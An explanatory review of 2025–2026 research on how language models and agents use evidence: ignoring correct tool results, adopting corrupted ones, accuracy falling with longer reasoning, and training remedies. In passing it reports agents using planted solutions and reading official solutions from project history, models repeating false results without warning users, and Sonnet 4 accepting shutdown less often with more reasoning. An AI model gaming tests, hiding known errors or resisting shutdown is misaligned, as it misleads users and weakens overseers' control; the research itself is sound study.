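In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained to write and run Python code while solving math problems. A language model reviewed more than 32,000 answers. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the reasoning contradicted the code's output, and in more than half of these conflicts the model being studied went with its reasoning.

In every combination of four models and four problem sets, at least 15% of the errors came from the model ignoring a correct result from the code.

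In one case, the problem asks for the smallest distance *a* between the origin and the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9, and wants the value of *a*². The squared distance to any point on the curve is *x*² + *y*². With *u* standing for *x*², this becomes

*u* + (*u*/2 − 9)² = *u*²/4 − 8*u* + 81

The expression is smallest at *u* = 16, where it equals 64 − 128 + 81 = 17. The model's code returned 17, but the model answered 18, which its own reasoning had produced. The squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the horizontal axis is 18, so the model may have assumed those points were the closest.

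This looks like textual inertia, not reliance on a prior. But the 15% is a share of errors, not of all answers. For a model that solves 80% of the problems, it would amount to 3% of all problems. The prompt for at least one family of models in the study, SimpleTIR, also encouraged some skepticism by saying of the code's result that "you can choose to believe or not believe it". And the study didn't vary how long the models reasoned.

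Agents also overlook useful results they weren't looking for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models saw the solution file in 79% to 81% of attempts but used it in 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b read about a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of attempts but called it in 0.5%.

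Engländer and colleagues had another model check the agents' reasoning after each discovery, and it found no case of an agent rejecting the solution as suspicious. In most cases, the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all. The agents solved many more tasks when the solution was in the user's prompt or in their own first step of reasoning, which shows they could use it.

### Believing a false result

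Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found the opposite problem. They tested 14 models with a web search tool, a code executor, and a sub-agent (another language model that summarizes documents on request), and corrupted the tools' results. A search for the German chancellor might return a former chancellor's name. The code executor's output might be from half to double the correct value, sometimes with the sign reversed.

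On average, the models adopted the false content in 68.0% of cases with web search, 40.1% with the sub-agent and 35.5% with the code executor. Some of this trust is reasonable, since a search is meant to supply information the model lacks. The researchers therefore looked separately at items that a model had answered correctly without the tool. On those items, the false result still replaced the right answer in 56.4% of cases with web search, 26.8% with the sub-agent and 33.5% with the code executor.

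More capable models don't clearly do better. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the false answer about half the time. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave Qwen2.5 models a tool that classifies items in a network. Agreement with the tool rose from 60% to 98% as the models got larger, even where a simpler tool had become more accurate.

Models often repeated a tool's false result even when their reasoning had identified the error. Yang and colleagues examined the final reasoning of two Qwen3 thinking models in cases where they adopted a false result from the code executor. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these cases and the correct value in 73%. For the larger model, the figures were 96% and 64%. The models almost never warned the user.

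Textual inertia would predict the reverse, that the model would keep the correct value it had written. Something similar happens when agents decide whether to keep searching. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents correctly judged that a failing source was returning nothing useful, then queried it again. Even after five such judgments in a row, most of the open models stopped searching and answered on fewer than one question in 200.

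### Why a test needs both kinds of result

Two of these studies involve numbers from Python code, but their tasks were very different. In the study by Yang and colleagues, where models adopted false output, the task was to find the value of a single arithmetic expression. The models were told to use the tool, so the code computed the entire answer. When its output was correct, six of the models gave the right answer 99.8% of the time. In the study by Xu, Ji and colleagues, where models ignored correct output, they had their own derivations to compare with the code. The code could be wrong because the model had set up the problem badly, and making the models trust their code every time lowered their accuracy.

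Whether a result appears to come from a tool or from the user also matters. When Yang and colleagues presented the false numbers as information from the user instead of as tool output, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The two conditions also differ in whether the model has a tool available, but the models could clearly reject those numbers. The same change made almost no difference with search results.

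An agent can both ignore correct tool results and adopt false ones if its trust depends more on the task and the source than on whether the result is right. A test needs both kinds of result to detect both failures, because an agent that believes everything would get full marks if every result were correct, and one that ignores its tools would do well if every result were false. An agent that adopts a false result is following its context too closely, so this failure isn't drift.

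Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, used both kinds of result and added a third condition in which the tool returned no evidence. They kept the prompt, the available actions and the number of steps allowed the same. These are some of the scores, out of 100, on HotpotQA questions and on FEVER, a test of checking factual claims:

| Test and model | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
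|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

GPT-4o gained 13 points from search when the results were correct, but lost 50 points when the search kept returning the wrong passages, although it could have answered many of the questions from memory. A test with only correct results would have missed this loss. Misleading results did much less damage when they came only at the start. Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1 on HotpotQA when later searches could return correct passages again, so it was able to revise what it had taken from the first result.

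### Search agents rewarded only for right answers

Rewarding only the final answer may contribute to these failures, as it may with documents. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested search agents trained with reinforcement learning on this kind of reward. They checked three links in each record:

- whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the results
- whether each search follows from the reasoning before it
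- whether the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each agent's reasoning made proper use of its search results. On HotpotQA, Search-R1 did so in 56.4% of cases and ReSearch in 58.6%. Their searches followed from their reasoning more often, in just over 80% of cases. A third agent, DeSA-7B, made proper use of its results in only 16.0% of cases, yet it answered 42.4% of the questions correctly, close to Search-R1's 43.3%. Correct answers are evidently a poor guide to whether the written reasoning draws on the evidence.

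But the answer may depend on the evidence even when the written reasoning does not. Another version of Search-R1 passed the check in only 23.6% of cases, yet was as accurate as the original. Its last piece of reasoning contained the answer just 12.2% of the time, so it may have answered from the search results without writing down what it had read. A counterfactual test would show whether it did.

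The researchers then trained a new agent, VERITAS-R1, with extra rewards for the links between evidence, reasoning and answer. Proper use of search results was about 14% higher than in a comparable Search-R1 model rewarded only for right answers, and accuracy also improved.

### Does more reasoning make agents use results less?

No published experiment seems to have varied an agent's reasoning budget while holding its tool results fixed. Changing the effort setting alone doesn't do this, because the agent can also take more steps and gather new evidence. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that higher effort led to more steps on SWE-bench Verified, though not on another agent benchmark, τ²-bench. A cleaner experiment would pause an agent just after a tool returns a result, then continue from the same record with different reasoning budgets, using a correct result in some runs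 and a false one in others.

Engländer and colleagues came fairly close to isolating the effect of reasoning effort when they ran gpt-oss-120b at three effort levels on Terminal-Bench. Among attempts in which the agent saw the planted solution, it used the solution in 17.7% at low effort, 36.7% at medium and 45.7% at high. Counting only these attempts removes any advantage that higher effort might have in finding the solution, but the agents still reached it by different routes. In AppWorld, the agent almost never used the solution at any effort level.

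Yang and colleagues compared ordinary and thinking versions of two Qwen3 models. The sub-agent's summaries were stored in advance, so both versions received identical text when they asked about the same document. The table shows how often they adopted plausible false content, with the ordinary version first:

| Model | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 81.9% → 63.1% | 42.2% → 32.5% | 52.2% → 39.4% |
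| Qwen3-235B | 75.7% → 57.7% | 38.6% → 35.5% | 37.9% → 19.2% |

The thinking versions resisted false results better with every tool, except that the smaller thinking model adopted wildly wrong output from the code executor slightly more often than the ordinary one did (30.9% compared with 26.8%). The versions may differ in training as well as in how much they reason.

Other evidence mostly points the same way. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort increased the share of five-task episodes it completed from 55% to 100%, partly because fewer searches failed. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes agents that, with thinking off, settled for a plausible guess from memory without looking it up. But thinking doesn't fix every kind of misplaced trust. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), sources with impossible statistics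 influenced four models about as much as sources with valid ones, whether thinking was on or off.

Some cases do fit the original worry about overthinking. Most models in *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex rules, did better with thinking, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. Based on the models' records, *CCTU* suggests that some models became more confident in a wrong first solution and stopped adjusting to feedback. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking corrected a failed query by adjusting its settings. With thinking, it changed several settings at once on each try and never found the right combination. Examples like this don't show how common the failure is.

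Reasoning does more visible harm when the agent has no suitable tool. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as the current time in a village, without giving them any tool to find out. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, with the same data and rewards, but only one had to write out its reasoning before acting. Before training, the model invented a tool in 34.8% of its answers. After training, the rate was 41.4% without written reasoning and 90.2% with it. The version that reasoned also learned its training task much better, so it may have learned more firmly that every question calls for a tool. Turning on thinking in Qwen3-8B, without new training, raised the rate only from 4.1% to 5.4%. When Qwen3-8B had an irrelevant tool instead of none, thinking raised the rate of inventing or misusing tools from 36.2% to 56.8%.

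## When longer reasoning lowers accuracy, is drift from the evidence the cause?

On some tasks, models become less accurate as they reason for longer. Researchers call this inverse scaling in test-time compute. Drift from the evidence is one possible cause, but longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to make a calculation error or abandon a right answer. To tell these causes apart, we need to know what the model relied on when it answered incorrectly.

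Gema and colleagues built tasks intended to make accuracy fall as reasoning gets longer. They gave them to nine models from 2025: three Claude models, three from OpenAI's o-series, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They compared reasoning lengths in two ways. With requested budgets, they told the model in the prompt to use a set number of tokens (or set an effort level, for OpenAI's models) and averaged all the answers given under each budget. With natural variation, they didn't mention a budget in the prompt and compared the five answers to each question by the length of their reasoning.

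### Irrelevant numbers and code

The counting task asks about pairs, such as an apple and an orange, so the answer is always 2. With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer, both when reasoning length varied naturally and when the prompt requested a reasoning budget. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% under natural variation, but not with requested budgets. When the distractors were Python code, Opus 4 fell to about 80% with larger requested budgets, while o3 improved.

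In one prompt, the user has a board game and a video game. The distractors are a 13% probability that the games are imported and statements that having more than 38 games is highly unlikely and that the number is probably even. Opus 4 answered 2 without reasoning. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it concluded more than once that there were two games, but kept returning to the percentages and answered 26, because 13 × 2 is even and below 38.

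Here irrelevant material in the prompt displaced the evidence. Textual inertia would have led to 2, which the model had already written. Prior knowledge doesn't directly explain 26 either, but it may have contributed, because the model's reasoning treated the word "Calculate" as a hint that the answer needed more than counting.

The distractors seem to lower accuracy only when they look like material for a calculation. When Gema and colleagues used remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or the opinions of other AI models, accuracy fell by about two points at most, even though some of the remarks suggested a wrong total.

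*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) examined attention in Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the mathematical version of the task. The model attended much more to the distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the same explanation, though a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong might also attend more to the distractors.

### Trivial questions that look like famous puzzles

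Gema and colleagues also wrote questions that resemble well-known paradoxes but have trivial answers. One describes a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models often treated it as the Birthday Paradox and began working through the complicated solution. Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate as they reasoned longer.

This is reliance on a prior, but one about the kind of problem rather than a fact about the world. The best evidence is that adding distractors tended to raise accuracy when the researchers requested reasoning budgets, most clearly for o3. The distractors made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so the models were more likely to answer the actual question. If irrelevant material were the main problem, adding more of it should have lowered accuracy.

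Longer reasoning doesn't strengthen priors in general. Gema and colleagues ran three tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize that require a model to override a strong habit. The model has to use a familiar symbol with a new meaning (such as π set to 462), give a famous phrase an unusual ending, or repeat an ungrammatical sentence without correcting it. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 mostly stayed level or improved with more reasoning. The exception was Sonnet 4 on the famous phrases, where accuracy dropped when reasoning was turned on but didn't drop further with longer reasoning.

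### A task where the first guess was better

In the grade prediction task, the model reads a record of a student's habits and predicts a grade from 0 to 10. The record includes hours of study, sleep and exercise, along with a stress level. Study time is the best guide to the real grades, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers score predictions by root mean square error:

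error = √(average of (predicted grade − actual grade)²)

Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mainly on study time to predict students' grades. With larger budgets, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep, exercise and stress, and the error grew. One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and exercised for 9, and had a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In the longest chain, it reasoned that so much exercise and so little sleep must hurt the student's work.

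This conflicts with the drift account. The model started from a sensible prior, that studying matters most, then gave more weight to other details in the record. Its predictions got worse as it used more of the supplied material. But the idea that students need seven to nine hours of sleep also comes from training, so the model partly replaced one prior with a more elaborate and less accurate one.

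Adding 8 or 16 other students' records with their grades largely solved the problem. Models could look for the most similar students and start from their grades. Longer reasoning then made almost no difference, except in o3-mini, which still got worse. But the examples have to be relevant. Gema and colleagues also constructed groups of students in which those who studied more had lower grades within each group but higher grades overall. The error was 0.2 to 0.25 when the examples came from the student's own group and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from another. The amount of reasoning had no visible effect in either case.

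### Long chains about logic puzzles

The last main task is a set of 200 "zebra puzzles". Each describes five to eight people in a row and gives clues about their hobbies, sports and other attributes, and the model has to work out who has what. Gema and colleagues estimate that filling in the largest grid takes about 6,400 tokens if nothing goes wrong, well within the 16,000-token limit.

When reasoning length varied naturally, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. In the shortest chains, the models worked through the clues in order. In the longest, they often tried every possible arrangement and expressed doubt about deductions they had already made. It is less clear here than in the other tasks what displaced the evidence. The clues stayed relevant throughout, and the model's doubts about its own deductions interfered, which is almost the opposite of textual inertia.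 Misstating a clue would be drift, while only exploring too many possibilities would not, and Gema and colleagues didn't count how often each happened.

### How much of this is drift?

The next table shows what seems to displace the evidence in each task and how many models clearly got worse with longer reasoning. For the paradoxes, it covers only the three models that Gema and colleagues discuss in detail.

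| Task | What seems to take over | Worse with larger requested budgets | Worse in naturally longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Irrelevant material in the prompt | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Counting, Python distractors | Irrelevant material in the prompt | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Disguised paradoxes | Prior (a memorised type of solution) | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Grade prediction, no examples | Less useful details in the record | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
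| Zebra puzzles | The model's own second thoughts | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Inverse scaling and drift therefore overlap only in part. The paradoxes fit the idea that long reasoning replaces the evidence with what a model learned in training. In the counting task, the evidence also loses influence over the answer, but to other material in the prompt. The grade predictions got worse as the model used more of the record, and the puzzles may not involve drift.

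The zebra puzzle results also depend on the setup. When the researchers requested more reasoning, four models did better and the other five showed no clear trend. If length itself lowered accuracy, requesting more reasoning should have lowered it too. More likely, a model that makes a false deduction runs into contradictions, writes more to resolve them and often fails. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a similar hypothesis from earlier work, that short answers come from chains that happened to start on the right path.

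When Gema and colleagues presented their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader raised this objection, writing that "confusion causes both length and errors". The reader was questioning the results for requested budgets, but the objection applies better to natural variation. There, the researchers sort answers by length, so confused answers can collect at the long end of the curve. Requested budgets prevent this because all answers given under the same budget are averaged together, whatever their length.

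R1's fall from 70% to 30% is the most dramatic result in the paper but one of the least secure, because it appeared only under natural variation. The Claude results on the counting task are more secure, because all three models got worse with larger requested budgets. With mathematical distractors, they did so even when told they didn't need to use the whole budget, so pressure to fill space doesn't fully explain the decline.

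The effect is also far from universal. Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no clear decline on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant information added. Their reasoning on these problems stayed below 1,000 tokens, so these results are only weak evidence about very long reasoning. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tasks are synthetic. Because they designed the tasks to expose the failure, the results show that it can happen but don't measure how often it does in ordinary use.

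They also gave the models questions about AI safety. When asked about being switched off, Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepted it 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with the most. o3's share rose from 72% to 76%, and most other safety tasks showed flat or noisy trends. A change like Sonnet 4's matters for safety, but it isn't drift from the evidence, because no supplied evidence determines a right answer to these questions.

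### Distractors in other tasks

Lee and colleagues tested whether distractors have the same effect outside simple counting. They added a random document, an unrelated chat or a "hard" distractor to 11 existing datasets, which covered document questions, mathematics, science, tool use and other tasks. A language model wrote the hard distractors to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 with no distractor to 70.8 with a random document and 48.0 with a hard distractor.

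They then ranked answers by length, as Gema and colleagues had done. Without distractors, the results were mixed. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate in every model and dataset they tested this way. This supports the finding that length and irrelevant material together lower accuracy, but it relies on natural variation in length, so the same objection applies.

Another of their results strengthens that objection. When a distractor more closely resembled the question, the models reasoned longer and were wrong more often. Making the distractor longer didn't make them reason longer in this way. Resemblance to the question therefore seems to cause both the longer reasoning and the errors, and it is unclear whether the longer reasoning itself also lowers accuracy.

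### Leaving a right answer behind

A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured this by cutting off a model's reasoning after each step and making it answer from that point. If the model answered correctly at an earlier cut but wrongly after its full reasoning, they counted the case as "harmful overthinking". In five vision-language models, this happened on 6.6% to 14.2% of MathVista questions.

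Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, classified what went wrong between the last correct point in the reasoning and the end. Only the visual errors are clear cases of drift from the image. They made up 73.8% of cases for ThinkLite-VL on the benchmark MathVision, but 18.0% for R1-VL on MathVerse, where 70.9% were logical errors. Calculation errors were never the largest group. In one visual error, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then invented a detail about the right-hand side and changed its answer to five. In one logical error, a model explained that herring would increase if gulls disappeared, then chose herring as the animal that would decrease.

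The problem also occurs on questions without images. Qwen3 reached the right answer and then lost it on 22.1% of the science questions in GPQA and 33.3% of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Some of these early answers may have been lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen3's reasoning chains averaged about 125 steps, so a model guessing at random would have had many chances to hit the right one. Luck is a less likely explanation on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

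Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, also studied competition mathematics. They forced a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 to reason for between 500 and 16,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to a peak of 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then fell slightly to 54.9%. They also report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, which is inconsistent with their accuracy figures. From 8,000 tokens onwards, they count 61 changes for the worse and 43 for the better, yet accuracy was about a point higher at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000.

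Their reading of individual reasoning chains is more informative. In 54 of the 80 cases where the model lost a right answer, it openly reconsidered that answer and rejected it. In one, it correctly found 220, then questioned whether it had counted some cases twice and changed the answer to 198. As in the zebra puzzles, the errors came from second-guessing.

Accuracy might fall even if nothing in particular replaces the evidence. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that increasing a model's thinking from about 1,100 to 15,980 tokens lowered its accuracy from 87.3% to 70.3%. It explains accuracy's rise and later fall with a simple probabilistic model in which extra thinking makes the answers more variable. A similar pattern on questions about images might therefore have nothing to do with how well the model perceives the images.

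### Training audio models to reason

Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, found that models that answer questions about sound often did worse with reasoning than without it, and worse still with longer chains of reasoning. They blame training that rewards only right answers in the right format, which does nothing to discourage invented or inconsistent reasoning. If so, the decline may be avoidable with better training.

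Their method, CESAR, uses the same kind of reinforcement learning as the GRPO studies of documents and images, but also rewards the reasoning itself:

reward = 5 × correct answer + correct format + consistency + keywords + (1 − length / 256)

The consistency term measures how many words the reasoning shares with the answer and the question. The keyword term rewards words about sound and signs of structured argument. The last term favours short chains, so a chain of 64 tokens scores 0.75 and one of 192 scores 0.25.

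After this training, reasoning improved accuracy instead of lowering it. The model reached 77.1% on the audio benchmark MMAU Test-mini, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o Audio. This is good evidence that reasoning doesn't have to make an audio model less accurate, and that training contributes to the problem.

The CESAR result is much weaker evidence about long reasoning, because accuracy peaked at about 35 to 40 tokens, a sentence or two, and the reward had pushed the model towards brevity. None of the reward terms compares the reasoning with the recording. A chain of reasoning can receive the full consistency reward by repeating words from the question and answer, even if it describes a sound that isn't there. Showing that CESAR improves grounding would require a counterfactual test with altered recordings.

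### Does the effect persist in 2026 models?

In most tests of newer models, more reasoning raises accuracy or makes little difference. On *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of spatial tasks for agents, Claude Opus 5 scored 35.0% at low effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. In *CLASHarness* (2026), where several agents with conflicting goals use a computer, going from low to high effort raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 7.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 3.7. The gains for Opus 5 (1.7 points) and GPT-5.6 Luna (0.3) were small enough to be due to chance.

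Longer reasoning also helps with at least one kind of logic problem. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on problems about what is in front of or behind what. Low reasoning effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points over no reasoning. On much larger problems, the model at low effort began to give inconsistent answers to equivalent versions of the same problem, but its accuracy stayed nearly perfect at medium and high effort.

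A model can fail tasks it solved at lower effort even when its average score rises. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort levels in eight models. On Terminal-Bench, every model failed some tasks at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 76 to 73 solved tasks out of 89 when its effort rose from high to extra high, losing eight and gaining five. But each model attempted each task only once per level. When the researchers repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance, so they aren't good evidence that extra reasoning does harm.

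The same study found that higher effort can make an agent consult outside material more. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the project history could contain the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. This is the opposite of relying more on its own reasoning, but it also means that part of the apparent gain from effort came from finding the solution. When the history was removed and internet access restricted, the model's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

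None of these tests repeated the tasks that Gema and colleagues designed to trigger the effect, so newer models might still fail on those. At least one other test has also shown a clear decline. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out physical mechanisms from images, using six-step questions. Moving from low to high effort raised the share of questions that OpenAI's Sol got entirely right from 59.5% to 74.0%, but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. *CaveBench* suggests that extra effort may lead a model to notice more details in an image without helping it interpret them correctly. If so, Gemini's problem would be like Opus 4's in the grade prediction task, where the model used more of the information it was given but used it badly.

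## What keeps long reasoning tied to the evidence?

Some remedies copy the evidence into the reasoning or show the model the image again. Others change what training rewards or give the model tools to crop the image and zoom in. Most of these remedies require retraining, and most of the tests used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Copying evidence into the chain

Whitecross and Rahimi found that small models often fail to look up a dictionary value after solving a math problem, and they designed RecaLLM to address this. It adds two special tokens to a model's vocabulary, which open and close a "recall span." The model writes normally except within these spans, where it can only copy.

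The copying rule works one token at a time. A program searches the prompt and everything the model wrote before the span for exact matches of what the model has copied so far, and collects the token that follows each match. The model must choose one of these tokens or close the span, because every other token gets a probability of zero.

Suppose the prompt contains the entries "2880: blue fox", "2887: blue owl" and "2890: red fox", and the model has just worked out that it needs the entry for 2880.

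| Copied so far | Tokens allowed next, besides the closing token |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any token in the searchable text |
| 2880 | : |
| 2880: | blue |
| 2880: blue | fox |

The dictionary contains "blue owl" but not "2880: blue owl", so a model copying entry 2880 can't slip into another entry. It could still start with 2887 instead and copy "blue owl" perfectly. The rule guarantees that a quotation is exact, but not that it is relevant. A quotation can also repeat one of the model's own earlier mistakes, because the searchable text includes its reasoning.

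The model learns when to open a span, and what to copy, in two stages. It first imitates 1,795 worked examples in which GPT-5.2 had turned references to the prompt into exact quotations. It then goes through reinforcement learning on 20,000 problems with prompts of at most about 10,000 tokens. Leaving out a small constant, the reward is

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.4 × (answer + evidence) / 2 + 0.4 × √(answer × evidence)

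Each component runs from 0 to 1, and "evidence" measures how well the copied text covers the relevant passages. A well-formatted response with the right answer earns about 0.4 if it copies none of those passages and 1 if it copies all of them.

With this training, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on lookups after a math problem rose from 23.0% to 97.6% with short prompts and from 7.5% to 86.3% with long ones. The training problems included this kind of task, so these gains are probably near the upper limit. On RULER, a separate set of long-text tests, the average score rose from 81.8 to 92.8. The training helped less on tasks that require writing at length about a text. The Qwen version's score for summaries rose from 41.3 to 44.0, but the score of a version built on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 39.2 to 31.0.

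Most of the improvement in lookups came from the training rather than the copying rule. Whitecross and Rahimi trained another Qwen model with the same data and rewards but no rule. Averaged over all prompt lengths, it got 72.1% of the lookups after math right, compared with 92.8% for the model with the rule. But the model without the rule did better on questions that draw on several documents (70.2 compared with 62.2). Exact copying helps most when every character matters, and it seems to limit the model when a paraphrase would do.

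The rule adds almost no delay, but it requires control over how the model chooses tokens, which users of closed commercial models don't have. It also depends on the model continuing to open recall spans. With the longest prompts, the Llama version opened fewer of them, and its accuracy fell.

### Copying less of everything else

RecaLLM may seem to conflict with *Copy Less, Ground More*, where the reasoning chains that copied the most were usually wrong. But Fang and colleagues found that correct chains copied more of the relevant text and less of the rest. Their training method, GEAR, rewards exactly that:

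reward = correct answer + 0.1 × overlap with relevant text − 0.3 × overlap with irrelevant text

Each overlap is the share of the chain's three-token sequences that also appear in one part of the prompt. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A correct answer therefore earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so copying from the prompt can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

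Fang and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models on 3,200 problems and tested them on other long-text benchmarks. These are the average scores of the smallest, with 9 billion parameters:

| Reward in training | Texts of up to 32,000 tokens | Texts of up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.7 | 59.2 |
| Correct answers only | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| Correct answers and relevant copying | 73.4 | 61.9 |
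| Correct answers, with a penalty for irrelevant copying | 72.0 | not reported |
| All three terms (GEAR) | 81.3 | 74.8 |

The model did worse with either copying term alone than with a reward only for correct answers. A model can earn the bonus for relevant copying by copying everything, and avoid the penalty by quoting very little. In the 35-billion-parameter model, adding only the bonus doubled the length of the reasoning on RULER, from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens. With both terms, the length fell to 2,066 tokens and the overlap with the prompt fell from 35.7% to 27.0%.

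GEAR therefore reduces the compute needed to run the trained model, but the training data has to mark which text is relevant. For ordinary documents, the researchers chose one to three passages at random and had a language model write a question that those passages answer. They kept the question only if a model could answer it from those passages alone.

RecaLLM also discourages indiscriminate copying. Its reward stops growing once a span covers enough of a relevant passage, and it penalizes the model for opening spans too often. Like GEAR, it teaches the model to select short, relevant quotations rather than transcribe the prompt, but it also makes the quotations exact. A developer could combine the two methods, though neither study tried this.

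### Showing the image again

Sun and colleagues removed the image partway through a model's reasoning to see how much it mattered. They also developed an early method for keeping reasoning tied to an image, Take-along Visual Conditioning (TVC, 2025), which brings the image back into the context as the model reasons. In *Remember-R1*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that processing an image repeatedly takes more computation and memory and may interrupt the reasoning. Their own model scored higher than TVC's 7-billion-parameter model on all seven benchmarks they used, but the two models also differ in their training.

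A second look doesn't always help. Peng, Lv and Hu (2026), in *ReGround*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decide when it needs one and what to look for:

1. The model reasons about the image.
2. If it decides to check, it writes a short diagnosis, such as a doubt about whether two lines are parallel.
3. The program inserts the same image again after the diagnosis.
4. The model reasons again and gives its answer.

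To test whether the diagnosis matters, Peng and colleagues changed only its content, not the points at which the model looked at the image again. The generic version was "Please look at the image again carefully."

| Before the second look | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second look | 68.2 | 35.5 | 27.0 | 64.7 |
| Generic request | 67.4 | 36.1 | 27.2 | 62.6 |
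| The model's own diagnosis | 72.0 | 40.0 | 29.8 | 71.5 |
| Diagnosis by a 72-billion-parameter model | 72.4 | 41.2 | 30.5 | 73.3 |

The generic request lowered accuracy on two benchmarks and barely raised it on the others. Peng and colleagues suggest that the request leads the model to second-guess correct answers. Comparisons with the top row need some care because its scores come from the original model, before the ReGround training. The trained model had also practised with specific diagnoses, which may have put the generic request at a disadvantage. But the gap between the generic request and the model's own diagnosis, nearly nine points on HallusionBench, is large enough to suggest that what the model looks for matters.

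In VisualSwap, by contrast, a generic request from the user restored most of a large Qwen model's accuracy. The researchers had changed the image, so the earlier answer was always wrong and reconsidering it could only help. In ordinary use many first answers are right, and a second look can replace them with wrong ones. Peng and colleagues found the same risk when they left out the training examples in which the model doesn't look again. The model then looked again about 85% of the time instead of 32%, and its accuracy on HallusionBench fell by 2.5 points.

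Roughly half of ReGround's improvement came from learning to reconsider its answer, and the rest from seeing the image again. Another version went through the same two stages of training but reconsidered its answer without seeing the image again. It gained 1.7 points on MathVista and 3.6 on HallusionBench, compared with 3.8 and 6.8 for the full method.

On a sample of 2,255 questions, ReGround raised accuracy from 61.2% to 66.1%, but it used 1.62 times as many tokens and increased the time per question from 0.79 to 1.39 seconds. The developers also had to build 68,477 training examples, for which the larger model wrote the diagnoses. The same training improved the newer Qwen3-VL-8B by 1.1 to 3.4 points on all eight benchmarks tested.

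### Leaving the looking to another model

In *Look on Demand*, Zhang and colleagues divide the work between two models. A text-only model does the reasoning and sends a question to a separate vision-language model whenever it needs a visual fact. The vision-language model receives the image and the question but not the reasoning so far, so an earlier error can affect its answer only through the wording of the question.

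This method needs no training. With Qwen2-7B as the reasoner and Qwen2-VL-7B as the observer, it scored 45.7% on M3CoT, a benchmark of visual questions that take several steps. The vision model alone scored 43.6% when it answered directly. Restricting the questions lowered accuracy:

| How the reasoner asks its questions | Accuracy on M3CoT | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, until it has enough | 45.7% | 24.3 |
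| Only one question | 40.0% | 12.4 |
| All planned at the start | 40.1% | 23.4 |
| Always seven steps | 42.7% | 72.5 |

The comparison with planned questions is the most informative because the two methods take almost the same time. It suggests that the reasoner often can't identify what to look for until it has begun to reason, which fits ReGround's result. A complete description of the image has the same weakness as planned questions, since it is also written before the reasoning begins.

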